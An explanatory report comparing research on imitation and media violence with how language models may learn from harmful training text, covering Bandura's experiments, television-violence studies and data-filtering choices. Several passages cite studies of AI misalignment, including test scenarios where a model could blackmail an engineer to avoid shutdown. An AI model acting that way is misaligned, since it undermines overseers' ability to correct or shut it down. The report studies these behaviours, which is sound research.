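# What research on imitation and media violence can and cannot tell us about language models trained on harmful text

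## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have studied when people copy aggression or wrongdoing they have seen. They have tested children in laboratories and followed teenagers for years, while other researchers have counted deaths after news reports and asked offenders how they learned to offend. The builders of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face a related question. These programs learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web and full of depictions of harm, such as murders in novels, massacres in the news, and stories in which an artificial intelligence turns on its makers.

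A developer who finds such a passage before training can keep it, delete it or rewrite it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam used automated filters to delete "not safe for work" content and personal data, and plan to add filters for individual harms later. But deletion also removes knowledge, since a model trained on no text about the Holocaust could not explain it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, therefore had a language model rewrite harmful web pages so that they explain the harm. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation between a child and a parent.

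Maini and colleagues also justify their method partly by citing "human developmental psychology". They compare the method to an upbringing, with safe material early on, painful subjects later in something like a classroom, and practice in refusing bad company. The comparison predates today's chatbots. The World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016) described work by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who proposed to teach machines right and wrong with fables and folktales, as parents do with young children.

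A more pessimistic version of the same intuition comes from the long argument about violence on television. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* raises the possibility that developers are teaching models to misbehave by showing them examples, and lists remedies: filtering out the stories, labelling them as good or bad, or adding stories about benevolent machines. Researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind thought the mechanism was probably real but called the problem "pretty hypothetical". Someone who compares the model to a well-taught child will lean towards rewriting the text, while someone who compares it to a child watching a violent film will lean towards deleting it. Neither comparison is evidence about a language model, and the evidence about violent films is disputed.

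Psychologists call a person whose behaviour others observe a "model". To avoid confusion with language models, this report uses *demonstrator* instead. A demonstrator can be an adult in the same room, a gangster in a film or a robot in a short story. *Observational learning* means acquiring a behaviour by watching or reading about a demonstrator.

### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Practice at this task, next-token prediction, is the dominant method of building such models, as *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) notes. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

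L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Suppose a story contains the words "the thief opened the safe and took the", and the next word is "money". If the model gave "money" a probability of 0.25, that position would add 1.39 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, it would add only 0.69. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make "money" more probable.

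The formula has no term for approval. It scores a passage in which the thief escapes the same way as one in which the police arrive, by how well the model predicts the text. But the model learns how probable a word is given the words before it, so "money" becomes more probable after words about a thief at a safe, and presumably after similar words. Only experiments can show how far the change spreads, for instance to an assistant with access to someone's bank account.

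Developers train language models in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Pretraining uses general text. Midtraining has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) places it between pretraining and post-training and says it mixes general text with more specialised data, often code, mathematics or instructions. Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers in example conversations, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely.

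The training stages use very different amounts of text. The open model documented in *Olmo 3* (2025) trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion for supervised fine-tuning. A model therefore trains on nearly all of its depictions of harm before anyone starts to shape it into an assistant.

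Text can also affect a model without any training. If a user puts a few sentences and their translations into the prompt (the text a model receives when someone uses it), the model will usually translate the next sentence the same way. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this "in-context learning" as learning that happens during use. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the text leaves the prompt. By contrast, text that has changed the weights can affect every later conversation.

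The same information can affect a model differently depending on whether it appears in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which models on average generalised better from new information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on it. The tests included reversals (from "A is B" to "B is A") and syllogisms. Results improved when the fine-tuning data also included inferences that a model had drawn from its prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares the prompt and the weights by how much each improves the model's predictions. Some of the improvement comes from information about the question at hand, and some from a general correction to the model's expectations, which even an irrelevant text can produce. A violent passage in a prompt might therefore change a response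 without giving the model any information about its task.

People show a loosely similar difference between short-lived and lasting effects. A violent film may make violent thoughts come to mind more easily for some minutes, and years of such films might or might not change a person's habits. Experimenters who test viewers straight after a film learn mainly about the short-lived effect, so it would be a mistake to read their results as evidence about changes to a model's weights.

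### Knowing about a harm and being disposed to commit it

A fraud investigator has to know how frauds work and should have no inclination to commit one. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between acquisition, which is being able to reproduce a behaviour, and performance, which is doing it unprompted. A language model's *disposition* is what it tends to do when nobody asks for the conduct in question.

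What a model knows and how it tends to act do not always change together. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude on documents describing the character and values the company wanted it to have. They worried that a version might recite the documents perfectly but act otherwise. Their results suggest more than recitation, because the versions that recalled the documents better also behaved better in a staged dilemma where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. But some gap between knowledge and behavior remained, since answers differed depending on whether a question was about what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think.

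Tice and colleagues argue that ordinary training text about AI systems gives a model both facts about such systems and expectations of how they behave, and that the model then fulfils those expectations. To measure this, they had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 4,174 short scenarios from texts on AI safety, each with two possible actions. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picked the action that AI developers would regard as harmful or disloyal. This rate is closer to a measure of disposition than a quiz about AI would be, but it directly measures a written choice, which is the model's prediction of what an AI assistant would do.

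The distinction affects what a developer should filter out. Deleting every description of fraud might weaken a model's disposition to commit it, but would probably also make the model worse at spotting a fraudulent invoice. If the disposition comes from something narrower, such as stories in which an AI cheats, a developer could deal with those stories and leave the rest of the text alone.

### Reading a small effect

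Much of the human evidence is reported as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the two measures have no straight-line relation, and at −1 or 1 one measure exactly predicts the other. The square of r is the share of variation the two have in common. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, combined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found r = 0.059 between playing aggressive video games and later aggression. Rounded to 0.06 and squared, this gives 0.0036, or about 0.4% of the variation. This figure is a rough guide, because they pooled regression coefficients, many of them adjusted for factors such as gender and earlier aggression. If both measures followed bell curves, about 52 of every 100 young people in the upper half for playing aggressive games would also be in the upper half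 for later aggression, compared with 48 of every 100 in the lower half for playing them.

People who agree on that number still disagree about whether it matters and whether it reflects any effect of the games. Drummond and colleagues set r = 0.10 in advance as the minimum for practical meaning. One reviewer of their paper wanted a threshold near 0.04 and another wanted one near 0.2, so the same result could pass or fail depending on the reviewer. *Meaningful Associations Redux* (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a study of nearly 12,000 children, an r of about 0.04 is almost certain to be statistically significant, so significance doesn't help in choosing a threshold.

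They also collect cases in which a tiny correlation is important. The result of one turn at bat shares only about 0.3% of its variation with a baseball player's season average (r = 0.056), but a player bats many times in a season. Across the whole population, the correlation between receiving the Salk vaccine and avoiding polio is only 0.011, because few people were ever exposed to the virus. Among those who were, by one calculation, it is 0.74. Anyone who thinks that violent media do real damage can argue that small effects add up, or that a weak average hides a strong effect on a few people.

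Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, want evidence before accepting such arguments. Repetition can weaken a response as well as strengthen it. Medical figures often include many people who were never at risk, whereas psychology studies rarely include many people whom the treatment could not affect. In some areas of psychology, nearly everything correlates with everything else, perhaps at levels up to r = 0.10. A figure of 0.06 falls within that range, which is a good reason to doubt that it measures the effect of games, though it does not prove that the effect is zero.

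The dispute continued in 2026, when Lacko, Machackova and Smahel published *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, a reply to Teng and Bushman, who had reanalysed their data on Czech adolescents and rejected their conclusions. The two groups disagreed, among other things, about how to score a teenager who plays several games, some more violent than others. Lacko and colleagues also accused Teng and Bushman of calling an effect small when it contradicts their theory but calling an even smaller effect meaningful when it supports the theory.

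Experiments on language models usually report percentages, which can't be compared directly with a correlation coefficient (r). When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from the training data, the misalignment rate on one set of questions fell from 45% to 31%. They could train otherwise identical models on different text, which no one can do with children, so background differences are much less likely to explain the result. However, their error bars show variation across eight versions of the prompt, not across repeated training runs, each of which took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Small effects may also matter more for language models, because a developer gives every user the same model. A harmful response that occurs in one out of 100,000 conversations would occur 10,000 times in a billion conversations.

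### What a useful analogy must supply

An argument from people to language models needs a finding that holds in people, a mechanism that explains the finding, and a reason to expect that mechanism in a language model. Many arguments offer only the finding. Suppose that violent films make viewers more aggressive for a few minutes because they raise the heart rate. A language model has no heart rate, so we could learn nothing about training text from this result, however many laboratories replicated it. Suppose instead that viewers learn from films how to expect different kinds of people to behave. Learning the same thing would clearly help a language model predict what characters do next during training, so the human finding would be worth testing in models.

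The comparison with upbringing is weak here because a child's inherited traits contribute to the result. Kind and firm parents may well raise a kind child, but the child is born with many relevant tendencies, including a tendency to become attached to its parents and to answer kindness with kindness. A language model starts with none of these, and training it on text in a parental tone does not supply them. Perhaps training on human writing produces something that serves a similar purpose, but that would need to be shown. Primbs and colleagues raise a comparable objection to the claim that psychology resembles genetics in building large outcomes from many small effects. Psychological influences, unlike genes, do not form a finite set that laboratories can measure accurately.

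A failed analogy leaves the question about models open, because a model may learn harmful behavior in a way that has no close human counterpart. Kutasov and colleagues think something like this happened with Claude. In their account, safety training left gaps in which the model treated a test scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. The misalignment rate was higher when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which would fit if safety training had tied good behavior to the name Claude and left the older expectations in place elsewhere.

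## Experiments with children who watched an aggressive adult

The distinction between acquiring a behaviour and performing it owes much to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who began experiments at Stanford University's nursery school in the early 1960s. Children watched an adult attack an inflatable clown called a Bobo doll, and observers recorded what the children did when they later had a doll themselves. Many theories of the time held that people learn to imitate only when imitation is rewarded. Bandura wanted to know whether a child could learn a new behaviour just by watching it, without trying it or being rewarded.

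### What the children copied

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, studied 36 boys and 36 girls aged from three to nearly six. A third of the children watched an aggressive adult, a third watched a quiet one and a third watched nobody. The experimenter and a teacher had already rated how aggressive the children usually were, so the researchers could match the groups.

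Each child who watched an adult sat in one corner making pictures with potato prints and stickers, while the adult sat in the opposite corner with a construction set. The quiet adult built for the whole ten minutes. The aggressive adult turned after about a minute to a five-foot Bobo doll, sat on it and punched its nose, hit its head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it about the room, saying things like "Hit him down" and "Pow". The researchers chose these acts because children were unlikely to invent them. Any child might punch an inflatable doll, but one who sat on it, punched its nose and shouted "Pow" was probably copying the adult.

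The experimenter then took the child to another room, offered some attractive toys, and after about two minutes said she was keeping them for other children. The researchers wanted to annoy every child slightly because they thought that watching aggression might by itself reduce the urge to be aggressive. The child then spent 20 minutes in the next room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons, a tea set and other toys. Observers behind a one-way mirror scored the child's behaviour every five seconds.

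All but two of the 24 children who had seen the aggressive adult performed some of the distinctive acts. In the other two groups, about 70% of the children scored zero for imitation. About a third of the children in the aggressive group also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", which no child in the other groups did, so these children were evidently copying the whole performance and not just the violence.

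There is less evidence that watching the aggressive adult made the children more aggressive in general. The three groups did not differ in how much they punched the doll in the ordinary way or played aggressively with the guns. Children who had watched the aggressive adult used the mallet aggressively on other objects 20.0 times on average, compared with 13.3 for those who had watched nobody, but this difference was not statistically significant. The quiet adult had a clearer effect on this measure. Girls who had watched the quiet adult averaged 0.5 aggressive uses of the mallet, compared with 13.1 for girls who had watched nobody and 18.0 for girls who had watched the aggressive adult. Children in the quiet group also sat still for more than twice as long as those in the aggressive group.

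### Rewarding and punishing the demonstrator

The adult's aggression in the 1961 experiment had no consequences, although aggression in life and in stories usually does. In 1963 Bandura and the same two colleagues tested 40 boys and 40 girls with an average age of 51 months. One group watched a five-minute televised film in which a man defeated another man through aggression, and a second group saw the same aggression severely punished. A third group watched vigorous but peaceful play, and a fourth saw no film. The children's imitation depended significantly on what had happened to the aggressor, although many children, especially girls, imitated very little. The researchers recognised that they had measured only what the children did, and called for experiments that would separate this from what the children had learned.

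Bandura published such an experiment in 1965. Children watched one of three versions of a film in which an adult attacked a Bobo doll. The adult was rewarded in one version, punished in another, and faced no consequences in the third. Each child then played alone, without instructions, in a room with a Bobo doll. *Albert Bandura*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Texas at El Paso, reports that the children who saw the adult punished imitated less of the aggression than the other two groups.

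The children who had seen a reward behaved much like those who had seen no consequence, so the reward seems to have added little. Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, suggests that this is because children expect adults to disapprove of this kind of behaviour, and so take the absence of punishment as permission.

In the second phase of the experiment, the experimenter asked the children to show what the adult in the film had done and offered them stickers and juice for every act they could reproduce. The gap between the groups largely closed. According to *Imitating the Actions of Others*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, almost all the children could imitate the adult's behaviour, whichever version of the film they had seen.

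Seeing the punishment had therefore made the children less willing to copy the adult, but it had not stopped them from learning how. If they had looked away or forgotten the acts because of the ending, offering juice and stickers could not have led them to perform the missing ones. The result is more convincing because free play came first. The other groups had already practised more of the acts by the time the rewards were offered, yet the children who had seen the punishment still caught up. The textbook compares this with what the psychologist Edward Tolman called latent learning, in which a rat explores a maze without any reward and shows that it knows the way only once there is food at the end.

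Acquisition and performance therefore need separate tests. Free play tests performance, and offering stickers for imitation tests acquisition. A child who imitates nothing during free play may still reproduce everything the adult did when offered stickers. Bandura notes that an even simpler way to test acquisition in people is to ask them. A person who has watched someone else get through a maze can recite the turns, whereas a rat can show what it learned only by running the maze.

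However, the offer of stickers both gave the children something to gain and implied that the adult in charge now approved. A child who had held back for fear of a scolding might have joined in for either reason, and we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

Experiments in other settings also found that seeing punishment restrained children. In a 1967 experiment by Rosekrans and Hartup, which Bandura summarises, children who saw aggression consistently punished imitated almost none of it, those who saw it consistently rewarded imitated the most, and those who saw a mixture fell in between. Porro (1968) found that a demonstrator's criticism of herself could also restrain children. After watching a film in which she broke a rule, 80% of the children who saw her approve of her own conduct handled toys they had been told not to touch, compared with 20% of those who saw her criticise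 herself.

Punishment can also have the opposite effect. Bandura points out that people who suffer for defending their rights may gain admirers, and that observers who think a punishment is unjust may feel free to behave cruelly themselves. Observers' reactions therefore depend partly on whether the punishment seems fair, which matters more for novels and news reports than for a short film about a doll.

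### From seeing to doing

In Bandura's theory, an observer copies a demonstrator only if four processes all succeed.

The observer must first pay attention. What people have the chance to notice depends largely on whom they spend time with, and Bandura contrasts members of delinquent gangs with Quakers. In his view, television holds attention so well that viewers learn what they see with or without an incentive. The observer must then remember what happened, as an image or, often more efficiently, in words. Someone who watches a driver take a route through a town will remember it better as "right, left, right, right, left" than as a series of pictures. Mentally rehearsing the behaviour also helps, which matters for acts that people could not practise openly.

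The next process is reproduction, which means being physically able to carry out the behaviour. A small child who has watched a parent drive may know how to do it, and may even be able to make each movement, but still be too short to reach the controls. The last process is motivation. In the 1965 experiment, the children who saw the adult punished had paid attention, remembered what the adult did and were physically able to copy it, but they lacked only a reason to. Bandura adds that motivation can also affect the earlier processes, since people watch more closely and rehearse more carefully when they expect a behaviour to be useful.

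A demonstrator's status affects how readily others follow. In a 1955 study by Lefkowitz, Blake and Mouton, pedestrians were more likely to cross a street against a red light when a man in executive clothing did so first than when the same man did it in patched trousers and scuffed shoes. Bandura's explanation is that high status usually indicates success, and successful people have often done things that worked, so an observer who is unsure what to do can reasonably take clothes or manner as a sign that someone's conduct is worth copying. This inference can easily be wrong, for example when an athlete recommends a breakfast cereal.

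Similarity to the observer also seems to matter. Macmillan's *21.3 Learning by Observation* lists it, along with success and admiration, as something that makes people likely to learn from someone. It also describes brain scans in which people's reward systems became active when they watched someone else win, especially when the winner was likeable and similar to them.

The 1961 experiment offers only limited support for the idea that children imitate adults of their own sex more. Boys who watched the aggressive man imitated more of his physical and verbal aggression than girls did. Girls who watched the aggressive woman imitated more of her verbal aggression than boys did, but that difference was not statistically significant, and each of these subgroups had only six children. The children also had views about who should behave aggressively. One said of the woman, "That's not the way for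 a lady to behave", while a boy who had seen the man said, "I want to sock like Al." Because only one man and one woman served as demonstrators, Bandura and colleagues could not be sure that the differences were due to the adults' sex rather than something else about them.

### How far the results reach

The experiments are good evidence that the children learned from the adult, even though a Bobo doll is a toy for hitting. The researchers scored ordinary punches separately, and the groups did not differ on them. They differed in odd acts and phrases that the children could hardly have got from anywhere else. The experiments are much weaker evidence of aggression, because the doll bounces back up and nobody gets hurt. A child who hits it with a mallet may have no wish to harm anyone, and these experiments can't show whether the same child would hit a playmate.

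The children may also have copied the demonstrator because they thought the adults wanted them to. One adult had shown them what to do with the doll, and soon afterwards another put them in a room with a similar one. The design of the 1961 experiment partly addresses this concern. The test took place in a different building, the demonstrator was absent, nobody had told the children to watch, and the experimenter sat in a corner doing paperwork. But she was the same woman who had invited the demonstrator to join in, so a child could still have taken the demonstration as a lesson.

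Children's guesses about what the experimenter wanted cannot explain the 1965 finding about acquisition, because in the second phase she told them exactly what she wanted, and they could do it only if they had learned it. Guessing is a more plausible explanation for the free-play result. A child who saw an adult punished might have concluded that the adults running the study did not want anyone to hit the doll. Bandura could accept much of this, since he thought observed consequences affect behavior partly because people learn from them what others approve of. But if the children held back for this reason, they might not do so in a place with different rules.

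The novelty of the toy and the acts also limits what these experiments can show. Children who have never seen a Bobo doll have few ideas about what to do with one, so they might rely on an example more than they would with a familiar toy or in a familiar quarrel. Bandura and colleagues chose unusual acts because it is hard to prove that a child learned something from a demonstrator if the child could already do it. This strengthens their evidence for learning but leaves open how much an example changes aggression that children already know well, and the 1961 experiment found no effect on ordinary punching.

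The experiments were also short. In 1961 the test began within minutes of the demonstration and lasted 20 minutes. Bandura's theory allows people to store what they see and use it weeks or months later, but these tests did not measure whether the children did. ShortCutsTV (2011), in a teaching article, explains why a longer version would be difficult. Over months or years, researchers could not control everything else that affects a child's development, and an experiment designed to make children lastingly aggressive would be unethical. The article cites a 2010 study by Suzuki and Lucas, who instead exposed animals to aggression by other animals, but the result may not apply to children.

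### An observed reward as a cue

Behaviour analysts, who follow the psychologist B. F. Skinner in explaining behaviour by its consequences, object to Bandura's term "vicarious reinforcement" for the effect of seeing a demonstrator rewarded. In behaviour analysis, reinforcement is a consequence that makes an individual's own behaviour more frequent, so a child who watches someone else get a sweet has received no reinforcement.

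Cigales (1995), in *Vicarious Reinforcement is a Result of Earlier Learning*, argues that the observed reward is a cue about which behaviour brings rewards. Suppose that Anne and Julia are waiting for a bus. Anne walks to the kerb, and Julia, who has not seen the bus coming, follows her and gets on. Julia is now more likely to follow Anne next time, because it worked this time. On this view, children have learned from many such occasions that they tend to be rewarded when they copy people who are rewarded.

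Cigales tested the idea with preschool children. In the first experiment, 32 children saw a demonstrator rewarded for certain choices and made the same choices, although they had not experienced the consequences themselves. In the second, 48 children saw consequences that conflicted with those they had experienced, and they did not imitate the rewarded choices. This is consistent with the demonstrator's reward being only information, since a cue loses its value once experience contradicts it. But the observed reward could also have acted as a weak reward to the children that their own experience outweighed.

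The two sides agree more here than their vocabulary suggests. Bandura also thought that people learn from observed consequences which actions others are likely to approve of, and he considered these consequences very unlikely to work by directly strengthening the observer's responses. They disagree more about where new behaviour comes from. Skinner's account requires a cue, a response and a reward. But a child who watches quietly makes no response and gets no reward, and the demonstrator may have left long before the child first copies the act. Bandura concluded that Skinner's account could explain why people use behaviour they have already learned, but not how they learn it by watching.

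Behaviour analysts reply that imitation can become a general habit. In an experiment by Poulson and Kymissis (1988), which Cigales describes, mothers showed 10-month-old infants 15 actions with toys and praised them for imitating ten. The infants also began to imitate the other five more often, although they were not praised for those. This explains how a child might copy an act that has never been rewarded, but not how the child remembers the act until it is useful. Cigales's own experiments tested choices between options, which require no new skill, so they are better evidence about performance than about acquisition. Even if the cue interpretation is right, the children in the 1965 study had still learned acts that they did not perform until someone offered them juice and stickers.

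If training on text resembles watching in this respect, stories in which wrongdoers suffer for what they do might make a language model less likely to imitate them, though it would still be able to. The model could seem harmless in ordinary use and still imitate them when a prompt or later training encouraged it.

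## How the portrayal changes the effect: experiments with television and stories

The children in Bandura's 1965 experiment all watched the same attack on a doll. Only the ending differed, and it changed how much of the attack they copied. Violence on television varies in many other ways, such as whether the attacker is a hero or a villain, whether there is a good reason for the attack, and whether the victim is visibly hurt. In *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues (2003) reviewed the evidence on which of these differences matter. They had run many of the experiments themselves. They thought the debate over whether media violence increases aggression was "essentially over", but they were much less sure which kinds of portrayal do the most harm.

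In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign young people to a violent or a peaceful film and then watch how they treat others. Björkqvist (1985), for example, showed such films to Finnish children aged five and six. Raters, who did not know which film each child had seen, recorded more hitting and wrestling after the violent one (r = 0.36). In experiments with students, researchers often measure how strong an electric shock the students are willing to give someone. To test one feature of a portrayal, though, a researcher needs two violent films that differ only in that feature, and such pairs are hard to make.

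### Consequences, reasons and likeable aggressors

The best-supported feature is what happens to the aggressor. Besides Bandura's experiments, Anderson and colleagues cite other work in which rewarded violence made viewers more aggressive. As in the 1965 experiment, a lack of punishment may be enough, so a film in which a robber gets away may encourage imitation even if it doesn't glorify the robbery.

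Experiments also link watching justified violence to aggression. In the usual design, someone working for the researchers provokes the participants, who then watch a violent film and get a chance to retaliate, for instance with electric shocks. Participants retaliated more when the violence in the film seemed warranted. One explanation is that seeing an offence rightly avenged makes viewers think their own revenge is appropriate too. But these participants were already angry with someone, so the results give little reason to think that watching justified violence would make a calm viewer aggressive toward a stranger.

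Lachlan (2003), in *Media Exposure's Impact on Latitude of Moral Sanction for Violent Reprisal*, pointed out that the films in this earlier research always paired justified violence with a likeable hero and unjustified violence with someone the audience disliked. Viewers might have responded to the character, the reason or both. Lachlan separated the two by showing 225 students a violent film clip under nine conditions. The attacker was likeable, unlikeable or neither, and had an acceptable motive, an unacceptable one or none that viewers could make out. The students then judged how much violence would be acceptable in a written scenario.

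Violence by a likeable attacker encouraged hostile responses whatever the motive, and seemed especially harmful when the motive was bad. The students also largely approved of violence when given neither a motive nor a reason to take sides, which is hard to explain if viewers need a justification. Lachlan measured only attitudes, so we don't know whether the students' behavior would have changed. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that justification has the separate effect earlier researchers attributed to it.

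An aggressor's appeal depends on more than resemblance to the viewer. In an experiment by Neely and colleagues in the early 1970s, African American children imitated white male actors more than African American ones. Anderson and colleagues suggest that power and charisma may matter more than shared race, age or sex. Leyens and Picus (1973) changed the viewer's attitude instead of the character, and found that a violent film had a stronger effect on people asked to imagine themselves as its protagonist.

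### Injured victims and realistic violence

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether seeing a victim suffer puts viewers off violence. In an unpublished study, Tannenbaum and Goranson angered participants, showed them a boxing film and then played one of three recorded endings. Participants who heard that the losing boxer had suffered and died gave less punishment to the person who had angered them than did those who heard a neutral summary or a story of success and fame.

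Hartmann (1969) used three films about boys playing basketball. In one, the game stayed peaceful. In the other two, it turned into a fist fight, with one film focusing on the attacker's punches and angry face and the other on the victim's groans and cries. Both fight films made participants give more shocks than the peaceful film did. Among participants who had not been insulted beforehand, aggression was somewhat lower after the film focusing on the victim than after the one focusing on the attacker, but the difference was not statistically significant. After the film focusing on the victim, insulted participants were more aggressive than those who had not been insulted, perhaps because people who are already angry find an enemy's pain satisfying.

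The largest of these tests found no effect. Gordon (1973), in *The Effect of Viewing Physical Consequences of Violence on Perceptions and Aggressiveness*, showed scenes from the film *The Chase* to 283 boys in the seventh to ninth grades in Jackson, Michigan. One group saw three men beat a sheriff, with his blood, swollen face and slurred speech left in. A second group saw the same beating with these removed by filters and cuts, and a third saw peaceful scenes. The boys then answered questions about how they would react to various provocations. Those who saw the bloody version rated it as more violent than the second group rated the clean one, so they had noticed the injuries, but their answers were no less aggressive. A questionnaire might miss an effect that would appear in a real quarrel, though the same doubt applies to positive findings from questionnaires.

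Malamuth and Check (1985) also relied on questions about attitudes. They played participants a recorded account of a rape in which the victim was either hurt and disgusted or sexually aroused and unharmed. Those who heard about the harm accepted fewer common myths about rape. This might be because the first recording corrected a myth or because the second one spread it. Education Week's *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows* describes University of North Carolina research in which public announcements against handgun violence influenced young people more when they showed the consequences. Unlike a crime drama, such an announcement has a single message, and viewers know what it is.

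Repeated exposure might reverse the effect. Viewers who see a lot of blood may stop finding it upsetting, and people who react less strongly to violence on screen tend to be more aggressive. Anderson and colleagues concluded that there were too few studies to say whether showing the harm helps.

The evidence on realism is a little more consistent. Several experiments found that realistic violence raised viewers' aggression more than violence in a fantasy or obviously fictional setting. But experiments with cartoonish violence also find effects, even in college students who know it isn't real. Realism therefore seems to change the size of the effect, and labelling a violent story as fiction would not make it harmless.

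### What the National Television Violence Study counted

In the 1990s the National Cable Television Association, an American industry body, paid for a three-year study of how television portrays violence. The researchers first reviewed earlier experiments to decide which features to look for. They were concerned that viewers might learn aggression, become indifferent to real violence, or develop an exaggerated fear of becoming victims. For the first year's report, *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997), they randomly selected 2,693 programmes, about 2,500 hours of television, shown on 23 channels between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m. over 20 weeks.

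The researchers defined violence as physical force intended to harm a living being, a credible threat of such force, or its visible aftermath when the act is not shown. They recorded each violent interaction between characters, how these interactions were grouped, and how the whole programme treated them. A shooting could therefore count as unpunished in its own scene even if the programme condemned violence overall. The study excluded violence in the news. Anderson and colleagues give the following figures from the study's three seasons.

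| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Programmes containing violence | 61% |
| Violent programmes with an anti-violence theme | 4% |
| Violent scenes with no immediate punishment or condemnation | nearly 75% |
| Violent interactions in which the perpetrator has attractive qualities | 44% |
| Violent scenes involving humour | nearly 40% |
| Violent interactions in which the victim shows no pain | 51% |
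| Violent programmes showing realistic long-term consequences | 16% |

The police may catch some of the unpunished aggressors before the programme ends, but almost 45% of programmes had bad characters who were rarely or never punished at any point.

These figures describe what was on television. The study's main analysis didn't test how watching it affected people's behaviour. The study's final report nevertheless claimed, as quoted by Education Week, that it "shows conclusively" that the likely effect of televised violence is to help people learn aggression. Counting scenes can't show that, so the conclusion depends on the earlier experiments. If those experiments confused the effect of a good reason for violence with the effect of a likeable hero, a count of justified violence is a poor measure of risk. Lachlan adds that, in the study, antagonists committed most of the violence and almost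 half of all violent acts were portrayed as justified. Villains probably commit many of the justified acts on television, and the older experiments never tested violence of that kind.

Others soon treated the study's list of risks as settled. Scharrer (2005), in *Sixth Graders Take on Television*, taught 93 pupils about the features the study called "high-risk": appealing perpetrators, justified violence, rewarded or unpunished violence, missing consequences and realism. On the questionnaire, agreeing that audiences are more likely to copy violence when characters get away with it counted as a more critical attitude. Agreement rose after four lessons. This shows that the pupils had learned the theory, or at least which answers their teachers wanted, but no comparison group went without the lessons.

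Humour is not on that list, although it accompanies much of the violence. It might make violence seem trivial, or it might signal that the violence shouldn't be taken seriously. Of the features usually suspected of encouraging imitation, humour has the weakest support. When Anderson and colleagues discuss which portrayals matter, they cite no experiment that compared funny and serious versions of the same violent act.

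### What the pooled experiments add

If features of a portrayal mattered a great deal, combining many experiments might show it. Paik and Comstock (1994) combined 217 studies from 1957 to 1990, then the most comprehensive analysis of its kind. According to Anderson and colleagues, the analysis found an average correlation between violent viewing and aggression of 0.38 in randomised experiments and 0.19 in surveys. Squaring these gives about 14% and 4% of the variation. For physical violence against a person, the experiments averaged 0.32. For criminal violence, the correlation was 0.13, or less than 2% of the variation.

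So the effect shrinks as the outcome becomes more serious, and it is smaller in surveys of ordinary life than in experiments. The difference between surveys and experiments is partly to be expected, because experimenters choose a strongly violent film, often provoke the participants, and measure the effect soon afterwards. Survey researchers have to detect the influence of one habit among everything else in a young person's life.

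Features that change the size of an effect are called moderators. Those that Anderson and colleagues report from Paik and Comstock concern the viewers. The effect was largest in children under five, but it did not fall steadily with age. In experiments, college students showed effects at least as large as those in children aged six to eleven. This comparison is unfair because researchers often measured behaviour in children and thoughts in students. The effect differed little between males and females.

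Wood, Wong and Chachere (1991), in *Effects of Media Violence on Viewers' Aggression in Unconstrained Social Interaction*, combined a narrower set of experiments. Children or adolescents saw a violent or a control film, then spent time together while observers recorded any aggression. This is closer to ordinary life than measuring aggression with a machine that delivers shocks. Violent films increased aggression on average, though not in every experiment. There was only suggestive evidence that the effect varied by setting or group. It was marginally stronger in laboratories than elsewhere, and in ordinary children than in emotionally disturbed ones.

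The second of these differences conflicts with the common idea that violent films mainly affect troubled children. Neither difference concerns the films' content. For most content features, the evidence of an effect therefore comes from individual experiments, many of them small and old, rather than from a pattern across the literature. Punishment of the aggressor is the exception, because it changed children's imitation in several experiments by different researchers.

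### Stories written to teach a lesson

Moral stories are a more direct test of endings, because their writers choose the ending to change behaviour. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) tested three such stories on 268 Canadian children aged three to seven.

Each child sat facing away from a table and tried to identify toys by their sounds, such as a quack for a duck. The experimenter then put down a toy whose sound gave no clue, told the child not to look, and left the room for a minute to fetch a book. A hidden camera showed that 198 of the children, about three quarters, peeked. The experimenter came back, covered the toy, and read the child one of four stories. In *Pinocchio* a liar's nose grows, and in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* a wolf eats the liar. In *George Washington and the Cherry Tree*, George admits to cutting down the tree,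 and his father praises him. The fourth story, *The Tortoise and the Hare*, has nothing to do with lying. The experimenter then asked whether the child had peeked.

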